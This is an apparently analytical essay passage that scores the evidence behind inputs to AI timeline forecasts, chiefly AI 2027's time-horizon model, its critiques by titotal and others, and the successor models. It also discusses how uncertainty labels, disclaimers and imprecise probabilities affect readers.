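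Narrower ranges can lower the result even if the best guesses stay the same. For quantities, the researchers fit the limits to the expert's answers, then calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. If the best guess is 10, limits of 1 and 100 give an average of 141/6 = 23.5, while limits of 5 and 20 give 65/6 = 10.8. The expected damage would fall by more than half because the expert was more confident in the same guess. Widening a range to allow for weak data would raise the estimate of harm as well as the uncertainty around it, whereas a separate quality grade would leave the estimate unchanged.

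Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. No verifiable data links a benchmark score to an increase in real attacks, so that link depends on judgement. They argue that publishing numbers is still worthwhile because other experts can see exactly where they disagree. They also note that incident data could contradict a prediction of ten times more damage, but could hardly contradict a prediction of "significantly" more. This is a good reason to publish numbers, but it applies equally to numbers published with quality grades.

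### Validity of the experts' inputs

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Malcolm Murray, a co-author, is also the lead author of both papers on misuse, so the report is not an outside review.

They consider specialists in the relevant field the most valid source of estimates, but few people know both that field and AI well enough. Skilled general forecasters might be a partial substitute, though nobody knows whether their ability extends to technical questions such as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Experts simulated by language models are cheap, and earlier work found their estimates coherent and plausible in direction. Their accuracy is unproven, however, and using language models to estimate the dangers of language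 models risks circularity. Human estimates don't provide a firm standard for testing them, because different groups of human experts disagree.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the reliance on experts partly to weak tests of AI systems. Benchmarks show whether a system can do something under controlled conditions, but a risk model has to estimate what happens when real attackers use the system against defenders who adapt. Experts fill the gap with judgement, and the paper warns that relying on them too much moves the uncertainty into their opinions. Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help, because more parameters can mean more guesses and a false impression of accuracy.

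Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models cover have not happened. The paper suggests two partial checks. Modellers can vary a doubtful input to see whether the result changes much, and they can compare single parameters with experiments, such as trials of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Only the experiments could improve an input's score for validation, because a model's result can be stable even if the model rests on a wrong guess.

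The proposal closest to a pedigree is a system for tracking the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and a confidence level. It is mainly meant to help modellers keep a model up to date, by showing which assumptions might no longer hold when a more capable AI system appears or someone documents a new kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues don't define the confidence levels or say who would assign them, so the system lacks the details that make a pedigree matrix usable by different people. They do observe that a model may be good enough for ranking protective measures but not for enforcing a limit on risk. NUSAP's assessment entry records this kind of judgement.

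### An IPCC for AI risk

Workshop participants also discussed an international body, modelled on the IPCC, that would compare independently developed risk models and publish a combined view. They recognised that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. Governments and AI companies would have strong motives to press a similar body to understate risk.

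Jackson and colleagues borrow the IPCC's institutional design, but they do not discuss its calibrated language or propose a scale for such a body to use. They suggest using several models with different assumptions and placing more confidence in results on which the models agree. The IPCC's separation of evidence from agreement would be useful here, because three models might agree because they all use the same nine experts' estimates of how benchmark scores translate into attacks. On the IPCC's grid, that would be high agreement with limited evidence.

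## Grading the inputs of an AI scenario: AI 2027 as a worked example

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published it in April 2025 with five technical supplements. In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on timing, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", defined as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. In the story, this system arrives in March 2027. In the model, 2027 was among the most likely years, but after allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

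### The model of April 2025

The forecast starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives the systems software tasks that skilled people have also completed, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that each system completes with a 50% success rate. This length is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon was about five times shorter in METR's original report. METR found in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The AI Futures Project remarks in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

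Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend until it reached the horizon that they thought a superhuman coder would need. These are the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Input | Value | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | 15 minutes, with no range | METR's measurement of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | A judgement between measured trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
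| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years). Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Opinion, with written reasons |
| Shape of the curve | Lifland: 45% faster than exponential, 45% exponential, 10% slower. Jurkovic: 40%, 50%, 10% | A few data points and an analogy with people |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research from a superhuman coder | Lifland: 8.5 times (2.5 to 40). Jurkovic: 5.5 times (2 to 20) | Opinion, with reasons in another supplement |

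All the horizons are in working time, so a year means 2,000 hours. Of the two smaller inputs, one adds four months for making the system fast and cheap, and the other subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they have released.

Only the 15 minutes comes directly from a measurement. The doubling time combines measurement with judgement. METR's trend gave 7 months over the whole period and 3.5 months since 2024, though the second figure is based on few models. Another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic considered these figures and chose 4.5 months.

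The two forecasters' required horizons differ by a factor of about 80. Lifland started with six months, based on real work timed against the best engineers. He then raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tests leave out much of what makes real projects hard and its human testers were neither top experts nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic noted that the human testers themselves scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so he thought AI systems with a one-month horizon might automate large parts of the research. Both arguments are reasonable, and we can't tell from METR's data which is closer to the truth.

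The guessed inputs have a large effect on the forecast. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is 73 months, which ends in spring 2031, whereas the median from his model was August 2027. Most of this gap of nearly four years comes from the shape of the curve and the speed-up of research.

Lifland put more weight on a longer method. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds months for each ability that the benchmark doesn't test. For the ability to work without constant feedback, Lifland added 6 months, Jurkovic 3 and forecasters at the company FutureSearch 18. Lifland got his range of about 0.8 to 45 months by guessing three factors and asking the language model o3-mini to combine them. The result seemed roughly right to him.

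Few modellers publish their reasons in this much detail, and a scorer could use these reasons much as the experts in the TIMER workshop used their cards. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The faster-than-exponential curve

If growth is faster than exponential in the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes online as titotal showed that the horizon then becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months, which approaches 10T as n grows. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

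The starting horizon and the required horizon therefore hardly matter on this curve. titotal pointed out that a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years could still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. Another reader put a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the published code. The median moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026. The April version gave no range for the 10%, and the supplement gave no calculation for it.

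Lifland and Jurkovic had offered several reasons for expecting some acceleration. METR's trend had sped up since 2024, and for people the step from a one-month task to a two-month task seems smaller than the step from one day to two. titotal replied that the recent speed-up could be a one-off gain from new training methods, and that language models learn from examples, of which there are far more for short tasks than for long ones. The forecasters withdrew a further argument, that companies now release models sooner after training them, because it turned out to count against acceleration.

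titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months for the same year. This is the most important result for grading the input, because it means that the measurements available in 2025 could not tell the two apart.

Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the forecast should ideally have included uncertainty about it. He still thought some acceleration plausible, especially at long horizons, where going from 100 years to 1,000 seems easier than going from one day to ten. He also defended using judgement to estimate several of the most important factors, which nobody has data on, rather than leaving them out. He said that even someone who rejected the accelerating curve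 but accepted the rest of the model would get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

That is a fair defence of including a guess, but not of how the supplement presented every guess. One chart showed a curve that was fitted to past RE-Bench scores and reached the level of the best humans in 2026. titotal found that the code never used this curve. Each forecaster had instead typed in a range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The ranges did appear in a table, and Lifland said the fit had informed them, though he agreed the supplement should have been clearer. A reader who saw the chart could easily have thought the date came from measured scores.

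titotal ran the model's formula for the research speed-up backwards and found that AI progress in 2025 would have to be 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic research 3% to 30% faster. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported an error in the code. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI should have multiplied the pace of algorithmic research by 1.87, but the code used 3.06, which made the median about nine months earlier. The error probably also explains titotal's result, because the intended formula never gives a speed-up below 1.

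Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. He added a range for the 10%, made acceleration more likely at longer horizons, and allowed for diminishing returns to research effort. The last change alone added 13 months to the simpler method's forecast. Together, the changes moved that method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, even though METR's data had not changed.

### The successors of December 2025 and February 2026

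The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both methods with a single model. It forecasts when an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff will arrive. The group's median for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, which it attributes mainly to a change in how it modelled AI's contribution to research, rather than to new evidence. It says that only some of the parameter values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

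The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizons along an accelerating curve. The group uses this curve mainly because it expects AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point the horizon should become infinite. Users who disagree can choose an exponential curve on the model's website.

Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the model. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reports that the parameter for the shape of the curve could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this parameter.

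Kwa built a model with eight parameters and no time horizon. It mainly tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which rises as available computing power and software efficiency increase. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The model has fewer guesses, but Kwa describes its parameter values as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. The two most influential parameters are how much more efficient AI has to become to raise the automated share from 50% to 73% of tasks, and how quickly software improvements get harder to find. His range for the first runs from about 4.5 times to 67 times. Dropping the required horizon removed one guess, but the date still depends on others. Kwa's guesses do concern quantities that researchers could measure more directly.

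### Where METR's measurements thin out

METR's trend is the best-supported part of all the time-horizon forecasts, but its support is weakest at the recent end, where forecasters begin extrapolating. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. METR therefore issued an updated version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It gave a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the full series since 2019.

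In March METR published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which can alter the slope of the trend. An increase from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5 and none of it to the older model, the Opus 4.5 value would be 256 minutes and the doubling time 4.3 months. Over seven further doublings, that would add about four months to a forecast.

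The time horizons of the newest models are even harder to estimate. METR gave "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, few of which take people that long. In June it published three values for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider them robust, so a forecaster who needs a current horizon has to choose a value.

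The pace was already in doubt, as a METR staff member describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the horizon might have been doubling faster more recently, so the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours.

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas will be years to decades, while the 90% horizon will be closer to hours or days. Someone could use either figure to describe how good AI is at coding, though the two differ by a factor of thousands.

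### Scores for the inputs

The scores below are illustrative, since no panel of experts has scored these inputs. Another scorer would probably change several of them by a point, and each such change moves the strength by 0.05. The scores use the pedigree matrix for parameters, from 0 to 4, and rate the evidence that the forecasters cite. So, unlike the hydrologist's estimate, a guess here gets no points for proxy just for being a guess at the right quantity. The doubling time has two rows because the evidence for it changes at about 16 hours.

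| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Theory | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, up to 16 hours | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Doubling time, beyond 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Speed-up of research by AI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Shape of the curve | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Required horizon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

**Doubling time, up to 16 hours.** METR's tasks correlate with the work of an AI company's engineers but omit much of its messiness, so the proxy score is 2. The data are direct measurements of a small number of models (3). No accepted theory explains why task length should double at a steady rate (1). Other forecasters rely on METR's procedure, and METR corrects it openly (3). Later models continued the trend, but METR made those measurements too, so the check is not independent (2).

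**Doubling time, beyond 16 hours.** The value now comes from measurements on shorter tasks, which makes it derived data (2). Extending a trend is an acceptable method, but people disagree about how far to trust it (2). METR has no reliable measurements in this range, so the value scores 0 for validation.

**Speed-up of research by AI.** Forecasters mostly have evidence about how much today's tools help, which is only weakly related to how much a superhuman coder would help (1). The figures of 5.5 and 8.5 are educated guesses (1). Economic models of research, with diminishing returns to effort, provide a partial theory of the speed-up (2). The method was new and its code contained an error (1). Surveys and trials of current tools offer an indirect check on the low end (1).

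**Shape of the curve.** METR's measurements cover only the early part of the curve (2). The 10% is a guess (1), the analogy with human work is a preliminary theory (1), and Lifland agreed that the choice was fairly arbitrary (1). titotal's two curves show that the existing data can't test the curve's shape (0).

**Required horizon.** A benchmark result is a weak guide to whether a company could do without its engineers (1). The number is an educated guess (1) with a rough rationale (1). The forecasters explained their adjustments, but the procedure gave answers that differed by a factor of 80 (1). Nobody can check the number before an automated coder exists (0).

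The last four strengths are close together, as were most of those in the TIMER workshop, so their order is not very informative. The difference between 0.55 and the rest is more informative.

### What the IPCC's rules would allow

An author team using the IPCC's situations A to F might place the same inputs like this:

| Input | Situation | Permitted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, up to 16 hours | D | "Horizons on METR's tasks doubled every 3 to 6.5 months (medium confidence)" |
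| Doubling time, beyond 16 hours | B | "Horizons will continue to increase (medium confidence)" |
| Speed-up of research by AI | B | "Automating all coding would speed up AI research (medium confidence)" |
| Shape of the curve | A | "Limited evidence, low agreement" |
| Required horizon | A | "Limited evidence, low agreement" |

The shape of the growth curve falls under situation A rather than B because the forecasters don't know its direction. Lifland and Jurkovic gave some probability to faster-than-exponential, exponential and slower-than-exponential growth. For the required horizon, Lifland's 80% range runs from one month to 1,200 years. The top is 14,400 times the bottom, so the range is too wide to give the order of magnitude that situation C requires.

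The supplement gave each of these inputs either a probability or an 80% range. Under the IPCC's rules, that would imply that the probabilities were well supported. A model can't take "limited evidence, low agreement" as an input, so a forecaster who followed the rules would have to publish conditional results that anyone can check, such as "If an automated coder needs a one-year horizon and the doubling time stays at four months, it arrives in 28 months."

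### How much each input moves the date

Suppose the best system has a horizon of 16 hours and the doubling time is four months. Reaching a required horizon of H hours then takes log2(H/16) doublings. One work-year is 2,000 hours, or 125 times the current horizon, so reaching it takes 6.97 doublings, or about 28 months. The table gives the months for three required horizons: one work-month (167 hours), one work-year and three work-years.

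| Required horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days | First doubling 4 months, each then 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 10 | 13.5 | 22 | 12 |
| 2,000 hours | 20 | 28 | 45 | 21 |
| 6,000 hours | 25 | 34 | 55 | 24 |

METR's two doubling times come from the same table of measurements and differ only in which models they include. For a required horizon of one work-year, that choice moves the date by about two years. The choice of data can therefore matter as much as a guessed input.

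In the last column, the first doubling takes four months, so reaching any required horizon takes at most 40 months. Even Lifland's upper limit of 1,200 years, or 2.4 million hours, takes only 33.5 months, compared with 69 on the exponential curve. A forecaster who adopts the accelerating curve and varies only the required horizon will find that it has little effect, and may conclude that it doesn't need much scrutiny. But the accelerating curve is itself a guess, and adopting it hides the uncertainty in the required horizon.

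These calculations also start from a 50% horizon, but the AI Futures Project sets its required horizon at 80% success. If the 80% horizon is still one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the starting point is 3.2 hours, and reaching 2,000 hours takes 37 months instead of 28.

To estimate the effect of faster research on the 28 months, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and that AI speeds up only this half. They intended the speed-up to grow smoothly from about 1.1 today to its final value. With a final value of 8.5, the 28 months shrink to 18. They shrink to 23 with a final value of 2.5 and to 14 with a final value of 40.

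### The inputs on a diagnostic diagram

The same strengths can go on a diagnostic diagram, with the danger zone again at the top right. Sensitivity here is the number of months between the earliest and latest dates, with a base case of 2,000 hours and four months:

| Input | Values tried | Months to an automated coder | Difference | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, beyond 16 hours | 89 to 196 days | 20 to 45 | 25 | 0.35 |
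| Required horizon | 167 to 6,000 hours | 13.5 to 34 | 21 | 0.20 |
| Shape of the curve | Each doubling 10% shorter or 10% longer | 21 to 38 | 17 | 0.25 |
| Speed-up of research by AI | 2.5 to 40 times | 14 to 23 | 9 | 0.30 |

The required horizon is furthest into the danger zone, since it has the weakest support and nearly the largest effect. The doubling time is the highest point on the diagram, a little to the left of the required horizon. Its strength is 0.35 because all seven doublings in the base case are beyond 16 hours. Plotting it at 0.55 would give the extrapolation credit for measurements made on shorter tasks. The research speed-up is lower down on the right, but it might not stay there, since the median moved by more than a year when Lifland corrected his treatment of diminishing returns.

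The vertical positions depend heavily on the values tried. The TIMER researchers varied every input by 50% in each direction. Here, varying the doubling time that much puts the date 14 to 42 months out, while varying the required horizon puts it 24 to 30 months out. The required horizon would then drop out of the danger zone, although nobody knows it to within 50%. With Lifland's original range for the required horizon, from one month to 1,200 years, the date would vary by 55 months and the required horizon would be at the top.

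Kwa's result of 2028 to 2049 also spans much more time than the 17 months that the shape produces here. One likely reason is that growth in computing power and research staff slows in the later years of the full model, as the AI Futures Project has explained. Each doubling then takes longer, so an input that would otherwise delay the automated coder a little can delay it a lot.

### Kokotajlo's change from three years to one

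In spring 2026, Kokotajlo publicly cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, citing the impressiveness of Claude Opus 4.6 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The cut was only one cause. The group had also switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added results for newly tested models. Kokotajlo reduced his doubling-time estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his from 5.5 to 4.5. The update lists no change to Lifland's required horizon, yet his median moved at least as much as Kokotajlo's, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

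The simple calculation roughly shows the proportions. Starting from 16 hours, reaching 6,000 hours takes 47 months at 5.5 months per doubling, and reaching 2,000 hours takes 28 months at 4 months per doubling. The lower required horizon accounts for 6 to 9 of the 19 months saved, depending on which change is applied first, and the faster doubling accounts for the rest. The full model doesn't divide up so neatly, but the revised guess about the required horizon may well have contributed a third or more of the shift, alongside the new data. A reader who saw only the new date could have attributed all of it to faster measured progress.

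The same evidence may also be counted twice. A strong result from Opus 4.6 raises the measured horizon, and Kokotajlo took the model's impressiveness as a reason to lower the horizon required. Lowering the requirement is legitimate if the model did more useful work than its horizon would suggest. If people were impressed mainly because it could do longer tasks, the trend already included that improvement.

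When asked why the two forecasters differ, Lifland mentioned an argument of Kokotajlo's that he didn't feel he fully understood. The argument is that an automated coder needs a horizon only long enough for its abilities to grow faster than the length of its tasks. Lifland told readers of the AI Futures Project blog that the biggest consideration outside the model's parameters was probably "a pure vibes-level difference". This is a good reason for the rating of "low agreement" in the IPCC's terms.

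### Measuring uplift instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The horizon threshold and the curve's shape are the two weakest inputs in the scored table. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

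The simplest version has three inputs. Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2 times, the uplift of an automated coder at 20 times, and the time it takes for (uplift − 1) to double at 5 months. That means (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The guessed endpoint now matters much less. The full model gives a median of 32 times instead of 20, and using that figure adds only 3.5 months. The weak spot has moved to the starting value, for which the evidence ranges widely:

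| Current uplift | Source | Months to 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lowest figure from a METR study, which METR thinks too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey of April 2026 | 13 |

The growth rate is just as uncertain. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Allowing for an unusually strong latest model gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. He acknowledges that employees probably overestimate their own speed-up.

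Forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results before choosing. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

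Researchers can measure the starting uplift now, and a randomised trial that avoided the selection problem in METR's study could considerably narrow the range of 13 to 44 months. They can't yet measure the required horizon, because no experiment today could show which time horizon would let a company do without its engineers.

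## Whether labels would stop guesses being trusted like measurements

Scores like those for AI 2027's inputs can change what people think of a forecast only if four things happen. Someone has to mark the guesses, and the marks have to appear with the result that people repeat, such as a year. Readers then have to notice the marks and trust the result less. If any of these steps fails, people will still trust the guess like a measurement, however carefully a panel scored it.

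### From the guess to the year in the title

Marking a guess is the easiest step, because forecasters know which numbers they guessed. The AI 2027 supplement gave reasons beside each input, and when the AI Futures Project presented its December 2025 model, it used the label "intuition" for one way of forecasting advanced AI. But the supplement had no general warning for its first eight months. In an online discussion in 2025, Lifland said he hadn't explicitly considered adding a prominent one, perhaps because it seemed obvious to him that any such forecast relies on intuitive estimates. When critics raised the matter, he hesitated, because a disclaimer might lead people outside his community to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

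It is harder to get the label into the headline. In AXRP's interview *50* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in early 2024. By February 2025 that median had moved to 2028. A post by the group, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, quotes Kokotajlo's main reason at the time, that Lifland and Jurkovic's modelling had convinced him. The story still kept 2027, which the team considered one of the most likely years, and changing the year would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the timelines supplement as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

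The year in the title therefore had its own pedigree, which grades for the inputs in the supplement would not have covered. An accurate label for the year would have been something like "one author's median from early 2024, since revised to 2028".

### Caveats that readers miss

Two participants in an online exchange about AI 2027 disagreed about whether caveats work. One said that authors make up some numbers and add about a dozen caveats, and readers always ignore the caveats and complain that the authors claimed to be rigorous. The other replied that what readers ignore depends on how authors communicate. A title like "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to miss. Even that range would understate the uncertainty, since the successor model's two main forecasters each have more than 100 years between their 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence.

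Press coverage of the successor model gives some support to both. The AI Futures Project's post lists errors in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Three of the five implied that the group had been confident of 2027, although the scenario had stressed its uncertainty several times. Four compared the old most likely year with the new model's result for median inputs, which are different statistics. The group accepts some blame for that comparison because it had not reported its old medians prominently. Four also credited Kokotajlo with a date calculated from Lifland's inputs, though the top left of the website showed whose inputs they were.

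Journalists at four publications missed a statement of whose numbers these are, which is much simpler than a pedigree. The group then changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. This is probably a better fix than a bigger label, because a journalist who copies the first date on the page now gets the one they think they are copying.

The experiments on readers also suggest that a label's position matters. In the second eye protection trial, the word "low" in the graphic reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no label. If the label were behind a link that only one reader in eight opened, as with the IPCC's definitions in Budescu's online survey, the average effect would fall to about 0.03, which hardly matters. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different labels and topics.

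Readers can also misread a label. Those who saw "low" thought that eye protection worked less well, and someone who sees "weak evidence" beside 2028 may similarly conclude that the event is far off. But weak support means that the true date could be earlier or later. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger thezvi, makes this point about the April 2025 model, where wider ranges for the inputs make both slow and fast progress more likely. A label for a date should therefore give the chances in both directions, which would be harder to misread than "weak". In the AXRP interview, for example, Lifland recalled roughly a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it would take until the late 2030s or beyond.

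### Lifland's defence of intuitive estimates

One critic of the April 2025 model complained that its inputs came from intuitions that nobody else could reproduce. Lifland replied that forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive is important, and that a forecast covering every major factor needs intuitive estimates of several important parameters. He argued that publishing such a forecast is still worthwhile, because it advances public understanding and makes the forecasters' reasoning more transparent than a vague justification without a model.

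The critic objected to the presentation, not to publishing. The critic said the forecasters should put the assumptions that most constrain the result first, not only in appendices. They should also test how the result responds to changes in the inputs and publish the tests. The critic had run some and concluded that the faster-than-exponential curve and the speed-up of research by AI almost completely determined the result, while available computing power, current abilities and the abilities required made no meaningful difference.

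Lifland agreed a model with more tests and justification would be better in an ideal world. But he said it would have taken much longer, and he guessed it would have led to similar conclusions about how plausible 2027 was. The critic believed the tests showed otherwise, and the exchange ended without agreement.

The critic seems to have the better case on presentation. Changing one input and rerunning the code is the easy part of what the TIMER researchers did, and moving two sentences from an appendix to a summary would take almost no work. Lifland later said he was "very open" to the criticism that the possibility of acceleration should have been more prominent. His case for publishing still holds, since the critic could run the tests only because the code was public.

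The critic also disliked the analogy between AI systems and human workers, comparing it to climate researchers basing a claim about the Earth on what might be happening on Jupiter. Lifland answered that climate is easier to model, that even climate researchers disagree about parameter settings on qualitative grounds, and that intelligence analysts and skilled forecasters often rely on intuitive estimates.

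Another critic worried that some people who cannot check the work would see pages of elaborate numbers, feel unable to argue with what looked like serious expert research, and end up convinced even though the document wasn't really trying to convince them. Lifland sympathised, having had the same concern about other people's forecasts. He had tried to be clear about how uncertain and "scrappy" the model was, and asked what further caveats the critic would have recommended.

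The worry had some basis. Lifland acknowledged elsewhere that Scott Alexander, who redrafted the scenario to make it more engaging, and others had sometimes cited the length of the supplementary research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. Lifland thought this argument mostly held up but could mislead. Length is evidence of effort, but an estimate of the required horizon that rests on opinion is still not a measurement.

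In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt answered Lifland's question by suggesting that the front page call the scenario a best guess that used mathematics to combine its authors' "arbitrary intuitions". Lifland found this fairly reasonable except for "arbitrary", since few people had spent as much time thinking about the subject as they had. He drafted a disclaimer for the supplement, which he and Jurkovic added in December 2025. Lunt had told him it would do little good, because most readers never reach the supplements and the citations, statistics and academic look of the whole document contradict its disclaimers.

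Lunt is probably right about where readers stop reading. The disclaimer is also too general to help readers who find it, because it says that the forecast relies on judgement without saying which parts do. A sentence on the front page could have helped more: "The date depends mainly on guesses about whether progress will keep accelerating and how capable an AI must be to replace a company's coders."

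### Why a flawed model can be better than a vague forecast

thezvi defends the forecast on the grounds that its flaws were visible. Critics can take apart a model with published inputs and code, and its makers can then improve it. Most statements about the future of AI would fare worse under the same scrutiny, because the person making them would soon have to admit to having made something up. People also have to make decisions in the meantime, and thezvi thinks that estimates with reasons attached help them do so. None of this requires the model to be good. thezvi agrees with titotal's central criticism, that essentially all of its inputs should have been treated as uncertain.

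The record partly supports this defence. titotal and others found errors within about three months, and Lifland changed the model in response. He told AXRP that another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems earlier but hadn't written a long post about them.

But criticism can come after many people have already seen a forecast. titotal had intended to ignore this one and wait for its predictions to fail, and examined it only because it kept spreading, including through a YouTube video with millions of views. Those viewers saw the numbers before the critique was available. A grade printed at publication would have reached them with the numbers. Lifland was also disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario, so publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it.

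Explicit models and quality labels depend on each other. For example, experts can score a required horizon of ten years only if the forecaster has written it down and given reasons for it.

### Imprecise probabilities

A third participant in the discussion with Lifland would have changed the numbers instead of labelling them. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether the median for some input should be 40 or 50, either because they have no reason to prefer one or because they have no good way to weigh the reasons on each side. Most forecasters would pick one or settle on 45, but this participant would keep every median from 40 to 50. The forecast would then be a set of probability distributions, called an imprecise probability, much like the nested sets that the 2018 proposal recommended to the IPCC. The set should be wider for events with less precedent.

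A very wide single distribution does not achieve the same thing, because a forecaster can spread the probability of AGI's arrival over a century and still claim to know that the midpoint is 2030 and not 2035.

The argument is that forecasters' intuitions become reliable when events often prove them right or wrong, and nobody has had such feedback on the arrival of AGI. Success on other questions may therefore not justify a precise median for AGI. The participant still thought some medians were less plausible than others, and trusted an intuition that 2060 was too late.

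For example, the simple calculation for an automated coder gave 28 months. A forecaster who can't choose between required horizons of 167 and 6,000 hours, or between doubling times of 89 and 196 days, would have to report that the central estimate could be anywhere from 10 to 55 months.

Another participant objected that such a range is not a probability, just as a range of numbers is not a number, and that its advocate was refusing to state a median. Lifland agreed that nobody could estimate the inputs precisely, but he didn't think this made the work less valuable, since it offers a framework for thinking and shows others how the forecasters reason. The advocate replied that if the forecasters' beliefs are imprecise, an imprecise forecast would show their reasoning more transparently.

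The advocate is probably right on that last point, and imprecision has a practical advantage over a label, because a headline writer who copies the whole range also copies some of the doubt. They can still copy only one end, and "automated coders in 10 months" would make an attractive headline. A range from 10 to 55 also doesn't show which guess made it so wide, and ranges barely reduce readers' trust, so imprecise forecasts would still need a few words about their weakest input.

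### Problems with the grades

Forecasters know best where their numbers came from, but they have reasons to grade them generously. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's modelling and evidence have "noticeably improved" and that its members feel somewhat more confident. This may well be true, but the people who judged the improvement also built the model and chose how much weight to give each of its methods. Lifland's hesitation over the disclaimer shows that even a candid forecaster is tempted to grade generously. The obvious remedy is for forecasters to write down where each number came from and for other people to score it.

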